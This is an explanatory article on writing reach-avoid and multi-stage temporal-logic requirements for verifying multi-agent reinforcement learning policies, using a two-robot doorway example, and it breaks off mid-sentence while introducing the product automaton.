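# Reach-avoid and multi-stage temporal specifications for verifying multi-agent reinforcement learning policies

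## Agents, policies and the runs to be checked

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. An agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn in a shared environment, as a fleet of warehouse robots might. Training gives each agent a policy, which is a rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the agent observes to an action. Verification is the attempt, after training, to establish whether the behaviour of the finished policies meets a requirement written beforehand, without changing them.

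Many such requirements concern the order of events. A reach-avoid property requires the agents to reach a target without first entering an unsafe state. A multi-stage property requires them to complete several subtasks in a stated order, usually while avoiding certain things. Rewards express both kinds of property poorly. A reward can subtract points for each collision but, as Gross (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, that only trades collisions off against progress. It cannot enforce a bound such as "at least 99% of runs reach the goal without a collision", which a temporal formula can state directly.

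Two robots start in rooms joined by a doorway one cell wide, robot A on the left and robot B on the right. Each must reach the other room. At every step, a robot either moves forward or waits, and the robots collide if both are in the doorway at once. The task would be trivial for either robot alone, but together they can fail by both entering the doorway or by both waiting forever.

### From a game to a Markov chain

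The standard model of several agents in one environment is the Markov game, or stochastic game, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces to Shapley (1953) and Littman (1994). It has a set of states, a set of actions and a reward for each agent, and a transition function P(s′ | s, a₁, …, a_N) that gives the probability of each next state s′ when the N agents take actions a₁, …, a_N in state s. In the doorway example, a state consists of both robots' positions, and a joint action is a pair such as (forward, wait). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and actions.

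Agents rarely observe the whole state. Robot A's sensor, for example, might cover only the doorway. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) describes the usual arrangement for teams, in which training may use any available information, including the true state and the other agents' policies, but at run time each agent acts only on its own observations. This makes memory valuable, because an empty doorway looks the same to robot A whether B has already come through or is about to enter, and A can tell the two situations apart only if it remembers B passing. Policies that use only the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than policies that use the history. The memory is often the hidden state of a recurrent neural network, a vector of numbers that the network carries from one step to the next.

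The joint policy is the policies of all agents taken together. If each agent i picks action aᵢ with probability πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) after its own history hᵢ, then the team picks the joint action a = (a₁, …, a_N) with the product of those probabilities. Fixing the joint policy settles every choice of action, and what remains is pure chance. For policies without memory, the probability of moving from s to s′ is

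P(s′ | s) = Σₐ π(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a),

where the sum runs over joint actions. This is the induced Markov chain. A program can build it from the starting state outwards: query the networks for their actions, add the states those actions can lead to, and repeat for each new state until none is left.

Gross (2025), in *Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking*, did this for agents that take turns. A variable in the state records whose turn it is, and a small wrapper passes the state to that agent's network, so the separate networks behave as one policy. For three trained agents collecting coins on a four-by-four grid, the model checker computed a probability of 0.36 that a collision eventually occurs, using the whole chain without sampling trial games.

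A verifier checks one fixed policy per agent, so it doesn't have to search for the best joint policy. Amato notes that this search, under partial observation, is NEXP-complete for finite problems, which in practice means roughly doubly exponential effort. With two possible observations and ten steps, a single agent has 1,023 observation histories, and with two actions it has 2¹⁰²³ deterministic policies.

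Some of the difficulty returns when policies have memory. If robot A's next move depends on its hidden state, positions alone no longer determine what happens next, so the state of the chain must also include every agent's hidden state. Hidden states are vectors of real numbers, and there can be far too many combinations to list. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) counts recurrent policies among the field's open challenges because tools that cover the possible hidden states with a simple enclosing set tend to include states that no real history produces, and then report violations that can never occur.

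### Runs and temporal formulas

A run is a sequence of states produced when the agents act in the environment. To describe a run, an engineer chooses atomic propositions, which are basic statements that are true or false in each state, such as "the robots collide". A labelling function labels each state with the propositions that are true in it.

The doorway example uses six labels. In *start*, both robots are on their own sides. In *A in*, robot A is in the doorway, and in *A across*, A is through while B still waits. In *B in*, B follows through the doorway, and in *done*, both robots are across. The label *crash* marks a collision. Four temporal operators cover most of what engineers want to write, and ¬ means "not".

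| Operator | Requirement | A run on which it is true | A run on which it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next: X *A in* | *A in* holds in the following state | start, A in, … | start, start, … |
| Eventually: F *done* | *done* holds now or in some later state | start, A in, A across, B in, done, … | start, start, start, … for ever |
| Always: G ¬*crash* | no state is a crash | start, start, start, … for ever | start, crash, … |
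| Until: ¬*crash* U *done* | *done* comes at some point, with no crash at any step before it | start, A in, A across, B in, done, … | start, crash, … |

The run in which both robots wait for ever satisfies "always no crash" but fails "eventually *done*". It also fails the until formula, because until requires its right-hand side to become true at some point. "Eventually *done*" is a special case of until, true U *done*, and "always *p*" means "not eventually not *p*".

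Three logics build on these operators. Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for reasoning about computer programs, allows any combination of them, and an LTL formula is true or false of a single run. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an office robot that must keep returning to two offices forever, stay out of the conference room whenever it is busy, and visit the break room at least once. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) bounds the probability that a run satisfies a condition. For example, P≥0.99(¬*crash* U *done*) requires the two robots to get through safely with probability at least 0.99. Signal temporal logic (STL) describes real-valued quantities over intervals of time, such as "the gap between the robots stays above half a metre for the next ten seconds",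 and also measures by how much a run satisfies the formula.

### One decision or a whole run

Much of the work on verifying neural networks concerns a single decision. The engineer fixes a region X of inputs and a set Y of bad outputs, and the verifier searches for an input in X that the network maps into Y. For robot A, X could be every sensor reading that shows the doorway occupied, and the bad output would be "forward". Marzari and colleagues call this step-wise verification, and they call checking whole runs of policy and environment together multi-step verification. Control engineers call the two open-loop and closed-loop verification. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) also uses these terms, and the competition poses open-loop problems.

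A policy can pass a check on single decisions and still fail over a run. *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (Amir, Corsi and colleagues, 2022) tested 780 networks trained to steer a wheeled robot to a target using seven distance sensors. It included only networks that had succeeded in at least 96% of training attempts. A verifier then looked for sensor readings on which a network drives into an obstacle although another direction is free, and found such readings for 752 of the networks. Of the other 28, 26 failed a check spanning several consecutive decisions.

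Those checks look for endless loops. In the simplest case, the robot turns left by 30 degrees and then right by 30 degrees, which returns it to where it began with exactly the same sensor readings. A deterministic network gives the same output for the same input, so the robot keeps turning left and right forever. It never reaches its target, but no single decision in the loop can cause a collision because the robot only turns on the spot. Two chained copies of the network are enough to expose this loop, while a full circle of 30-degree turns takes twelve. The one-step queries usually finished in seconds, but the twelve-step queries usually took hours, and some hit the twelve-hour limit.

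ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, shows why one-step rules may not prevent accidents over a whole run. Researchers have checked an early neural-network version of it against rules such as "if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, command a turn". Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked whole encounters instead. They assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows every command instantly and an intruder that flies in a straight line, and their method took less than a minute to find near mid-air collisions. In one, the aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turns it back in. Any turn command satisfies the rule, but whether the turn helps depends on how the aircraft moves and what the system commands next.

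The mismatch also occurs in the other direction. In the 2026 paper on written weights, Gross had language models write small networks for a simulated taxi and then computed the exact probability that each met its requirement. One network had to finish two jobs without ever carrying a passenger on low fuel. It chose an optimal action in 98.4% of states but met the requirement with probability 0. Two others, which only had to finish both jobs, chose an optimal action in just 39% of states and succeeded with probability 1. A score over states includes states the taxi never visits, where even hundreds of wrong actions don't affect the result, whereas one wrong action on its route can make it fail.

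Marzari and colleagues sort the field by temporal scope, paradigm and strength of guarantee. The paradigm is either formal, covering every case within the model, or probabilistic, estimating or bounding how likely a violation is. Their table of tools and papers has only three entries marked multi-step, and they found no standard benchmarks for multi-step methods. The mature tools therefore mostly check single-step properties, which establish less about a policy than multi-step properties do.

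Besides recurrent policies, the survey's other open challenge is multi-agent policies. For cooperative teams, it proposes that the team violates its property if at least one agent chooses a bad action for some hidden state it could really reach. A verifier can then check each agent's network separately and in parallel, but Marzari and colleagues leave open when such checks guarantee the team's safety. In the doorway example, they can miss a collision. If both robots follow the rule "wait if the doorway is occupied, otherwise go", each network passes the check that its robot never enters an occupied doorway. But the doorway is empty at the start, so both robots go and collide. Separate checks suffice when the team's requirement splits into conditions on each agent's own actions, such as a speed limit. Collision avoidance doesn't split this way because a collision depends on what both robots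 do together.

### What a check can return

The verification question depends on how the model treats uncertainty. In a random environment, every uncertain event has a known probability, and the verifier computes the probability that a run satisfies the formula. A nondeterministic environment specifies a set of possibilities without probabilities, such as any starting position in a region or any sensor error up to a limit, so the verifier checks that every possible run satisfies the formula.

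This choice can change the verdict on the same system. When Bak and Tran drew 1.5 million random encounters at equal altitude, on average about 17 ended in a near collision, roughly one in 90,000. The system has a small failure probability if the encounters are treated as random, but it fails if they are treated as nondeterministic. Even satisfying a specification with probability 1 is weaker than satisfying it on every run. If two hesitating robots have some fixed chance of resolving the standoff at each step, they wait forever with probability zero, but a run on which they do so still exists.

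Models can also mix the two. If a model leaves the agents' choices open, a model checker can compute the highest and lowest probability of satisfying the property over all the choices they could make. In a game, it can treat one group of agents as opponents of the other. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, splits the players into a coalition that tries to satisfy the property and one that tries to violate it.

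A check can find that the property holds or that it fails. If it fails, a good tool supplies a counterexample, which is an input or a run that breaks the property. For random environments, the check may return a probability or an interval that contains it. It may also return "unknown" because time ran out or the method was too coarse to decide.

*Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) notes that whole-run reach-avoid questions about a trained network can be written as exact optimisation problems, but that computing limits push people towards coarser approximations. A typical approximation encloses all the outputs a network could produce in a larger, simpler set. If that set contains no bad outputs, the property holds. If it does contain some, the network might never produce them, and *FAME* (2026) describes the result as a "don't know" state, in which the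 property may well be true but the verifier cannot prove it.

A verification method is sound if it never reports that a property holds when it fails, and complete if, given enough time, it always reaches a verdict instead of returning "unknown". The enclosure method is sound but incomplete. VNN-COMP 2025 awarded 10 points for correctly reporting that a property holds or is violated, gave none for "unknown", and deducted 150 for a wrong verdict. When tools disagreed, the organisers ruled for the tool reporting a violation only if it produced a valid counterexample. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it, but there is no equally quick way to check a claim that a property holds.

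Soundness also holds only for the model being verified. Bak and Tran proved their method sound for a version of the aircraft system that rounds positions, speeds and headings before the network receives them, and they warn that a "safe" verdict for this version does not carry over to the system without rounding. Ordinary computer arithmetic can also make a deployed program differ from the network's full-precision model. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) exploits such differences to mislead every sound verifier its authors knew of. When *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) ran verifiers on 912 benchmark programs with 900 seconds for each, most verdicts were inconclusive and 3% were wrong.

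## Writing a reach-avoid requirement for several agents

For a single robot, a reach-avoid requirement is the until formula ¬*unsafe* U *goal*. In *VeRecycle*, Lutz, Spaan and Lukina (2025) complete the specification with the target states, the unsafe states, the initial states and a threshold ρ. The system passes if the formula holds with probability at least ρ from every initial state. In their example, a warehouse robot on a slippery floor must get from the centre of one room to the centre of the next without touching a wall, with probability at least 0.88.

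Their safety condition covers every step before arrival but not the arrival step itself, so a robot that hits something in the same step that it reaches its goal still passes. Sharpless, So and colleagues (2026), in *Bellman Value Decomposition for Task Logic in Safe Optimal Control*, include the arrival step. The two readings agree when no state is both a goal and unsafe. The formula ¬*unsafe* U (*goal* ∧ ¬*unsafe*), where ∧ means "and", requires safety at the arrival step under either reading.

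With several agents, *goal* and *unsafe* both take more care to define. In the doorway example, a state is a pair of positions, A's and then B's, where L and R are the left and right rooms and D is the doorway. The robots start in (L, R), *done* is (R, L) and *crash* is (D, D). Each room has space for both robots, so (R, R) is safe. Let *goal A* mean that A is in the right room and *goal B* that B is in the left room. If robots can only wait or move forward, a robot that has crossed never leaves its goal, so several different requirements are equivalent. To distinguish them, suppose the robots can also step back.

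### Together or separately, once or for good

Each requirement in the table is stricter than the one above it. The run beside each requirement satisfies it but fails the next one down.

| Requirement | Formula | Run |
|---|---|---|
| Each robot reaches its goal at some time | (¬*crash* U *goal A*) ∧ (¬*crash* U *goal B*) | (L,R), (D,R), (R,R), (D,R), (L,R), (L,D), (L,L), then both wait for ever |
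| Both are at their goals at the same time | ¬*crash* U *done* | (L,R), (D,R), (R,R), (R,D), (R,L), (D,D), … |
| The same, and they never crash, even later | F *done* ∧ G ¬*crash* | (L,R), (D,R), (R,R), (R,D), (R,L), (D,L), (R,L), (D,L), … for ever |
| Both settle at their goals and never crash | F G *done* ∧ G ¬*crash* | both wait 100 steps, then cross one at a time and stay |
| Both settle within 20 steps and never crash | F≤20 G *done* ∧ G ¬*crash* | (strictest in the table) |

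The weakest requirement suits errands such as reading two meters, where a robot may leave once it has done its job, but it is too weak for exchanging rooms. In the run shown, A visits the right-hand room and goes home before B crosses, so both robots end up on the left. Checking this requirement also means recording which robots have already arrived, whereas *done* can be checked from the present state alone.

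The formula ¬*crash* U *done* does not restrict what happens after arrival, so two robots that cross safely and then collide on the way back satisfy it. In *Dual-Objective reinforcement learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations*, Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues (2025) use the term "reach-always-avoid" for the version that rules this out. One of their test cases is a simulated F-16 that has to fly into a region of airspace without crashing afterwards. If the simulator ends the run on arrival, nothing can happen afterwards, so the plain until formula is enough.

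"Eventually always *done*", written F G *done*, requires the robots to arrive and stay. It is equivalent to requiring this of each robot separately, F G *goal A* ∧ F G *goal B*. If A stays at its goal from step 10 and B from step 30, both are at their goals from step 30 onwards. The weaker formula G F *done*, "always eventually *done*", allows the robots to leave as long as they keep coming back. The run in which A steps in and out of the doorway for ever satisfies it.

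An engineer also has to decide whether each robot has its own goal. In one experiment in *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations via Temporal Behavior Tree-Guided Trajectory Repair* (2026), two simulated robots must cover two goal locations, one robot at each, and either robot may take either goal. The specification combines "eventually always goal 1", "eventually always goal 2" and "always avoid collisions". Using the same kind of specification for the doorway would be a mistake, because "one robot in each room" is true before either robot moves, so two robots that wait forever would satisfy it.

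### What counts as a collision

A wall is a set of positions that A must avoid wherever B is. A collision between robots depends on both of their positions, so it can only be described as a set of joint states. If the requirement covers only obstacles, the run (L,R), (D,D), (R,L) passes even though the robots collide at D.

A formula that includes ¬*crash* still needs a definition of *crash*. In *Multi-Agent Pathfinding*, Stern, Sturtevant and colleagues (2019) list the definitions in use for agents that move in steps on a graph. In a vertex conflict, two agents occupy the same cell at the same step. In a swapping conflict, they exchange neighbouring cells in a single step. In a following conflict, one agent enters a cell that another is just leaving. Most search-based planners forbid vertex and swapping conflicts but allow following conflicts. The names vary between papers. *Towards Information-Optimized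 Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2025) calls a swap an edge collision, whereas Stern and colleagues use "edge conflict" for two agents crossing the same edge in the same direction.

If *crash* leaves out swaps, the verdict can be worthless. Suppose that each room in the doorway example is a single cell, so the map is a line of three cells, and that *crash* now means that the robots share any cell. Two robots on a line cannot change their order without sharing a cell or swapping. Every run that reaches (R, L) without a crash therefore includes a swap, as in (L, R), (D, R), (R, D), (R, L), where the robots pass through each other at the second step. A verifier could correctly report that the team satisfies ¬*crash* U *done* with probability 1, even though real robots would collide every time.

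A swap involves two successive states, so a formula that forbids it needs the next operator:

G ¬(*A at D* ∧ *B at R* ∧ X(*A at R* ∧ *B at D*)),

plus three similar clauses for the other possible swaps. With these clauses added, no run on the three-cell map succeeds. That is the right answer, since the map leaves the robots no room to pass.

Whether agents stay in the world after arriving also affects which collisions are possible. Stern and colleagues distinguish "stay at target", where an agent occupies its goal until everyone has finished, from "disappear at target", where it is removed on arrival. If A's goal is the cell just inside the right-hand room, B cannot get out once A has arrived and stays there, but can pass if A disappears. A simulator that removes agents on arrival can therefore hide a blockage that would occur in a real building.

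### Deadlines

Plain until sets no time limit, so a run in which the robots wait a million steps before finishing can still satisfy it. A bounded until, such as ¬*crash* U≤20 *done*, requires *done* within 20 steps. *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* (2026) gives the probabilistic version in continuous time, where the goal is to find the initial states from which, with probability greater than p, the system reaches a target set within a time horizon T and before entering an avoid set.

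A deadline can change the probability substantially. Suppose both robots wait at the doorway, and at each step A has a 10% chance of entering. Once A enters, *done* follows three steps later without a crash. Without a deadline, the probability of ¬*crash* U *done* is 1. To finish by step 20, A must enter by step 17, which has probability 1 − 0.9¹⁷, or about 0.83. With a deadline of 50 steps, the probability is about 0.993.

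A deadline can require the agents to reach the goal *by* step T or to be there *at* step T. The run (L,R), (D,R), (R,R), (R,D), (R,L), (D,L) reaches *done* at step 4, but A has stepped back into the doorway at step 5. With T = 5, the run meets the "by" deadline but not the "at" deadline. Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues (2026), in *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, list these as separate tasks and point out that the "at" version cannot be rewritten as an ordinary reach-avoid task. They propose a generalised task that a system can complete either by reaching a target no later than time T or by being in some other specified set at time T, while staying safe until then. For the doorway, the task could be "exchange rooms by step 20, or be back home at step 20".

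Experiments often impose a deadline that does not appear in the formulas. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) check 18 PCTL properties of drone teams that must capture three fixed targets on a 20-by-20 grid. Only one formula has an explicit bound, "all captured within 200 steps". But episodes last at most 200 steps, and they evaluate the other properties over the same horizon, so "never collide" means "do not collide in the first 200 steps".

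Two of the listed results also seem inconsistent. One property requires at least three captures with probability at least 0.7, and another requires "all captured" within 200 steps with probability at least 0.5. With three targets and 200-step episodes, these look like the same event. Yet the first property passes, while the second fails because its probability is only 43.8%. Either the two propositions differ in a way not visible in the formulas, or one of the results is wrong.

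### Two published definitions

Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026) define a multi-agent reach-while-avoid task in *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* and use certificate functions to prove that the agents satisfy it. Each agent i has its own initial set, goal set and unsafe set. On every run from the initial sets, agent i must never enter its unsafe set and must stay in its goal set from some time Tᵢ onward. In temporal logic, the requirement for agent i is G ¬*unsafe*ᵢ ∧ F G *goal*ᵢ.

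Casselman, Vinod and Li (2024), in *Multi-agent Reach-avoid MDP via Potential Games and Low-rank Policy Structure*, use a fixed final time T and a single reward for the whole team. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the one-player counterpart of a Markov game.) The reward for a run is a product of factors that are each 0 or 1:

A reach-avoid requirement for several agents can be written as R = ∏ᵢ [agent i is in its target set at time T] × ∏ₜ ∏ᵢ≠ⱼ [agents i and j are in different states at time t], where each bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. R therefore equals 1 if every agent is in its target set at time T and no two agents are in the same state at any time t, and 0 otherwise.

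The product is zero if any factor is zero, so a team in which one agent misses its target scores the same as one in which no agent moves. Because R is 1 on a successful run and 0 on any other, its average value is the probability that the whole team succeeds.

Some ordinary runs satisfy one definition but not another. In the comparison below, T = 5, the only obstacles are walls, and each room has separate cells where the robots can stand.

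| Run | Zhou and colleagues | Casselman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Both enter the doorway together, come out on the far sides and stay | satisfied | R = 0 |
| Both wait ten steps, then cross one at a time and stay | satisfied | R = 0 |
| Both cross by step 4 and stay until step 5, then wander between the rooms for ever without touching | violated | R = 1 |

The first run passes the reach-while-avoid definition because each agent's unsafe set contains only that agent's own states, so A's set cannot rule out the doorway only when B is there too. Zhou and colleagues clearly care about collisions, since the safety functions in their certificates take the neighbours' states as input and their simulated robots keep their distance from one another. But their task definition does not require this, and someone who copied only the definition would get a weaker requirement than they intended.

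The product reward also has gaps. It has no term for fixed obstacles, and it does not penalise swaps because it only compares positions at the same step. On the three-cell map, the run in which the robots pass through each other earns the full reward at T = 3.

### One probability or several

When behaviour is random, the requirement also needs a probability threshold, and one option is to set separate thresholds for safety and success. *An Abstraction-based Method to Check Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement-Learning Behaviors* (El Mqirmi, Belardinelli and León, 2021) does this for three agents that collect flags in a building watched by cameras. Agent 1's probability of being caught must be below 0.15, and its probability of reaching the goal area must be at least 0.85.

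In general, these two thresholds guarantee only that the agent reaches the goal uncaught with probability above 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70. Suppose that in 1,000 runs, the agent reaches the goal uncaught in 701, is caught before reaching the goal in 149, and is never caught but never reaches the goal in the other 150. It is caught in 14.9% of runs and reaches the goal in 85%, so it meets both thresholds, but it satisfies ¬*caught* U *goal* in only 70.1%.

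This gap does not arise in the flag-collecting game. An agent's navigation ends when it is caught or reaches the goal, so it can never do both. Every run that reaches the goal therefore avoids capture, and the joint probability is the full 0.85. The safety threshold adds almost nothing in this case, since reaching the goal with probability 0.85 already limits the probability of capture to 0.15. The simplest way to avoid working this out for each environment is to put a threshold on the joint formula, P≥0.85(¬*caught* U *goal*).

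Thresholds for individual agents guarantee less when combined, in the same way. If each robot in the doorway example gets across safely with probability 0.9, the probability that both do ranges from 0.8, if they never fail on the same run, to 0.9, if they always fail together. El Mqirmi and colleagues require success probabilities of at least 0.85 for agent 1 and 0.8 for each of the other two agents. The allowed failures add up to 0.15 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.55, so these thresholds alone would guarantee only a 0.45 chance that all three arrive. They therefore add a separate team requirement that all agents reach the goal with probability at least 0.8. Individual thresholds are still useful when some robots are worth more than others, which is the reason they give for including them.

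El Mqirmi and colleagues also require the probability that "all agents will be caught" to be below 0.15. Read literally, this limits only the chance of losing the entire team, so a team that loses two of its three agents on every run would pass. To protect each agent, the formula has to bound the probability that *any* agent is caught.

Adding up probabilities also gives a team-wide bound from smaller checks. The probability of any collision is at most the sum of the collision probabilities over all pairs of agents. For seven drones, which form 21 pairs, Farooq and Iqbal obtained a sum of 0.41%, close to the 0.38% they estimated by simulation. But the sum grows quickly with the number of agents. Ten drones form 45 pairs, and at 0.03% per pair the bound is 1.35%, which is over Farooq and Iqbal's 1% limit even if the true probability is below it.

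Another choice is whether the threshold must hold from every starting state or only on average. Lutz and colleagues require it to hold from every one. Farooq and Iqbal report a collision probability of 0.3% for five drones, averaged over random starting positions. A team that always crashed from 0.3% of starting positions and never from the rest would have the same average.

Requiring every agent to succeed may be unrealistic for large fleets. *Policy Synthesis for Finite Populations of MDP Agents* (Fu and Dubey, 2026) instead requires that, with a given probability, at least a certain fraction of the agents be in the target region at a chosen time t\*. This is stronger than requiring the *average* fraction to be high enough. If each of 100 robots independently arrives with probability 0.9, then 90 arrive on average, but the probability that at least 90 arrive is only about 0.58.

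To guarantee the required fraction with a stated probability, the average must exceed it by a margin. Fu and Dubey compute this margin from the variance using Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity falls far below its mean. For a 90% guarantee, the margin is three standard deviations. In the example of 100 robots, one standard deviation is 0.03, so the method certifies with 90% probability that at least 81 arrive. The true probability is well above 99%, but the bound is looser because it uses only the mean and variance.

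Their avoidance condition limits the fraction of agents in the unsafe region separately at each time up to t\*. This is weaker than limiting violations over the whole run. If the probability of a violation is at most 1% at each of 20 steps, up to 20% of runs could contain one, because the violations at different steps could occur in different runs. The two limits are equivalent if violations are permanent, for example because crashed robots stay where they are, since every earlier violation is then still present at the last step.

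### How narrowly a run passes

LTL and PCTL treat a robot that clears another by a centimetre exactly like one that clears it by a metre. The STL margin, also called robustness, is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if it fails. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) sets out the rules: "and" takes the smaller of two margins, "or" takes the larger, and until combines the two operations. For reach-avoid, let g(t) be how far inside the goal the system is at time t, and let q(t) be how far it is from violating the safety condition. The margin is

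max over t of min( g(t), the least q(t′) for t′ ≤ t ).

For each possible arrival time, the rule takes the smaller of the goal margin at that time and the smallest safety margin up to then, and it keeps the largest result. Suppose the two robots must stay at least 0.5 m apart. Both must be in their goals, so g(t) is the smaller of their two goal margins, and it is negative while either robot is outside its goal.

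| Step | Separation | q(t) | Least q so far | g(t) | Smaller of the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 m | 2.5 | 2.5 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| 1 | 0.7 m | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| 2 | 1.5 m | 1.0 | 0.2 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| 3 | 2.6 m | 2.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The largest value in the final column is 0.1, so the run passes with a margin of 0.1 m. The margin is small because the slower robot only just entered its goal. If both robots continue until they are at least 0.4 m inside their goals, the margin rises to 0.2 m, but it cannot rise further because of the near miss at step 1.

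Suppose they later turn back and pass within 0.4 m of each other. The reach-avoid margin stays at 0.2 because they have already arrived safely. Sharpless and colleagues define the reach-always-avoid margin as the smaller of the best g and the worst q over the whole run, so it drops to −0.1.

A margin gives a learning algorithm more information than a pass or fail result. *SafeDiSTL* (2026), a method for training teams under joint safety constraints, replaces max and min with smooth approximations so that the algorithm can calculate how a small change in each action would change the margin. However, the size of a margin depends on the units. If g were in centimetres and q in metres, the run in the table would score 0.2 instead of 0.1, but the sign would be the same.

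A margin also depends on when the program samples the run. If two robots swap places between samples and are one metre apart at both, q is 0.5 each time, even if they passed through each other.

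## Writing a task that has stages

Suppose the left room has a pressure plate that turns on a warning light over the doorway, and robot A must press it before either robot goes through. A robot can physically enter early, so the order has to be part of the requirement. Let *plate* mean that A is on the plate, and *door* that at least one robot is in the doorway. "Press the plate and go through" has at least three readings, and some runs satisfy one reading but violate another.

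| Formula | A presses, then both cross | B crosses, then A presses and crosses | B crosses, then A presses and stays on the plate |
|---|---|---|---|
| F *plate* ∧ F *door* | true | true | true |
| F(*plate* ∧ F *door*) | true | true | false |
| ¬*door* U (*plate* ∧ F *door*) | true | false | false |

The first formula sets no order. The second requires someone to enter the doorway after the press, but allows an earlier entry as well. The third keeps this requirement and forbids any entry before the press.

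*Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (Menghi, Tsigkanos et al., 2019) catalogues 22 patterns drawn from 245 requirements in robotics papers, and calls these three "visit", "sequenced visit" and "ordered visit". It writes the third as F(*plate* ∧ F *door*) ∧ (¬*door* U *plate*), which is true of exactly the same runs. A fourth pattern, "strict ordered visit", also forbids repeating a stage before the next one. In the doorway example, it could be written (¬*door* ∧ ¬*plate*) U (*plate* ∧ X(¬*plate* U *door*)). A robot that rests on the plate for two steps would then fail, because each step counts as a visit.

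The patterns describe one robot, which cannot be in two places at once. With two robots, A can move onto the plate in the same time step that B enters the doorway, and all three formulas in the table accept this. If the light must come on first, the third formula needs *plate* ∧ ¬*door* in place of *plate*.

### A chain of reach-avoid steps

None of these formulas requires the robots to exchange rooms or avoid a collision. The full two-stage task is

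¬*door* U (*plate* ∧ (¬*crash* U *done*)).

Each stage is a reach-avoid property. In the first, the team must reach *plate* while avoiding *door*, and in the second it must reach *done* while avoiding *crash*. No single unsafe set would work for the whole task, because the team must stay out of the doorway in the first stage but go through it in the second. The first stage does not need ¬*crash*, because a crash puts both robots in the doorway, which avoiding *door* already rules out.

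With k stages, goals g₁, …, g_k and unsafe sets u₁, …, u_k, the general form is

¬u₁ U (g₁ ∧ (¬u₂ U (g₂ ∧ … (¬u_k U g_k) … ))).

Each new stage is nested inside the right-hand side of the previous "until". Each avoidance condition stops applying when its stage ends. A condition that applies throughout the task therefore has to appear in every uᵢ, and one that must still hold after the task ends needs a separate "always".

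Guo, Işık and colleagues (2026), in *SpecMAGIC*, set tasks of this kind to teams of simulated robots that drive among coloured regions. In one, a robot must reach green while avoiding blue and yellow, and then reach magenta. Their harder tasks have more stages, such as

¬*magenta* U (*blue* ∧ F(¬*yellow* U (*green* ∧ F *magenta*))).

In this formula, the F in front of the inner until cancels the apparent requirement to avoid yellow between blue and green. F requires only one step at which "no yellow until green" is true, and the step when the robot reaches green qualifies, whatever happened before. A robot that drives through yellow on its way from blue to green therefore satisfies the formula. All nine single-robot formulas in the harder set have an F in this position. Without it, the inner until starts as soon as the robot reaches blue, and the robot must avoid yellow until it reaches green.

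### The task automaton

To check a staged formula, a program must track the run's progress through the stages. A task automaton is a finite-state machine that does this. It starts in an initial state, reads the labels of one environment state at a time, and moves between its own states according to a fixed table. The automaton for the two-stage task has four states.

| Automaton state | Labels it reads | Next automaton state |
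|---|---|---|
| 1: plate not yet pressed | *plate* | 2 |
| | *door* without *plate* | failed |
| | neither | 1 |
| 2: plate pressed, exchange not finished | *done* | accepted |
| | *crash* | failed |
| | neither | 2 |
| accepted | anything | accepted |
| failed | anything | failed |

Let P be the cell with the plate, in the left room beside L, so that A has to return to L before it can enter the doorway. On the run (L,R), (P,R), (L,R), (D,R), (R,R), (R,D), (R,L), the automaton moves to state 2 when A presses the plate, stays there for four more steps, and accepts at the last step. If B enters the doorway before A presses the plate, the automaton moves to "failed" and stays there, because no later step can satisfy the until once it has been violated.

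Not every broken avoidance condition is final, though. In the formula F(*plate* ∧ (¬*low* U *done*)), *low* means that A's battery is low. If A presses the plate, runs low, recharges, presses again and then finishes without running low again, the run satisfies the formula, because the second press can count as the end of stage one. A correct automaton therefore returns to state 1 when the battery runs low, whereas one that moved to "failed" would wrongly reject the run. Mistakes like this are easy to make when translating a formula by hand, but software can do the translation instead.

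The automaton can be much larger than the formula. *DeepDFA* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2026) notes that for formulas about finite runs, the automaton's size is doubly exponential in the formula's length in the worst case, though it is often small in practice. A fixed order helps keep it small. Ten subtasks in a set order need ten unfinished states, one for each stage. If the team may do them in any order, the automaton needs a separate state for each combination of finished subtasks, which makes 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 unfinished states. Umili and colleagues use a small task of this second kind, in which an agent must visit a pickaxe and a gem in either order before a door, and always avoid lava.

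### Adding the stage to the state

The positions (L, R) occur twice on the successful run above. A should step onto the plate the first time and head for the doorway the second time. A policy that receives only positions cannot distinguish the two occasions. If it always chooses the plate, A steps on and off it forever, and if it always chooses the doorway, the team fails at once. If it chooses the plate at random with probability 90%, the team succeeds on at most 90% of runs, and on the successful runs A presses the plate ten times on average.

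The remedy is to make the automaton's state q part of the state. The result is the product of the environment and the automaton. If ℓ(s′) is the set of labels true in s′ and δ is the automaton's transition table, then

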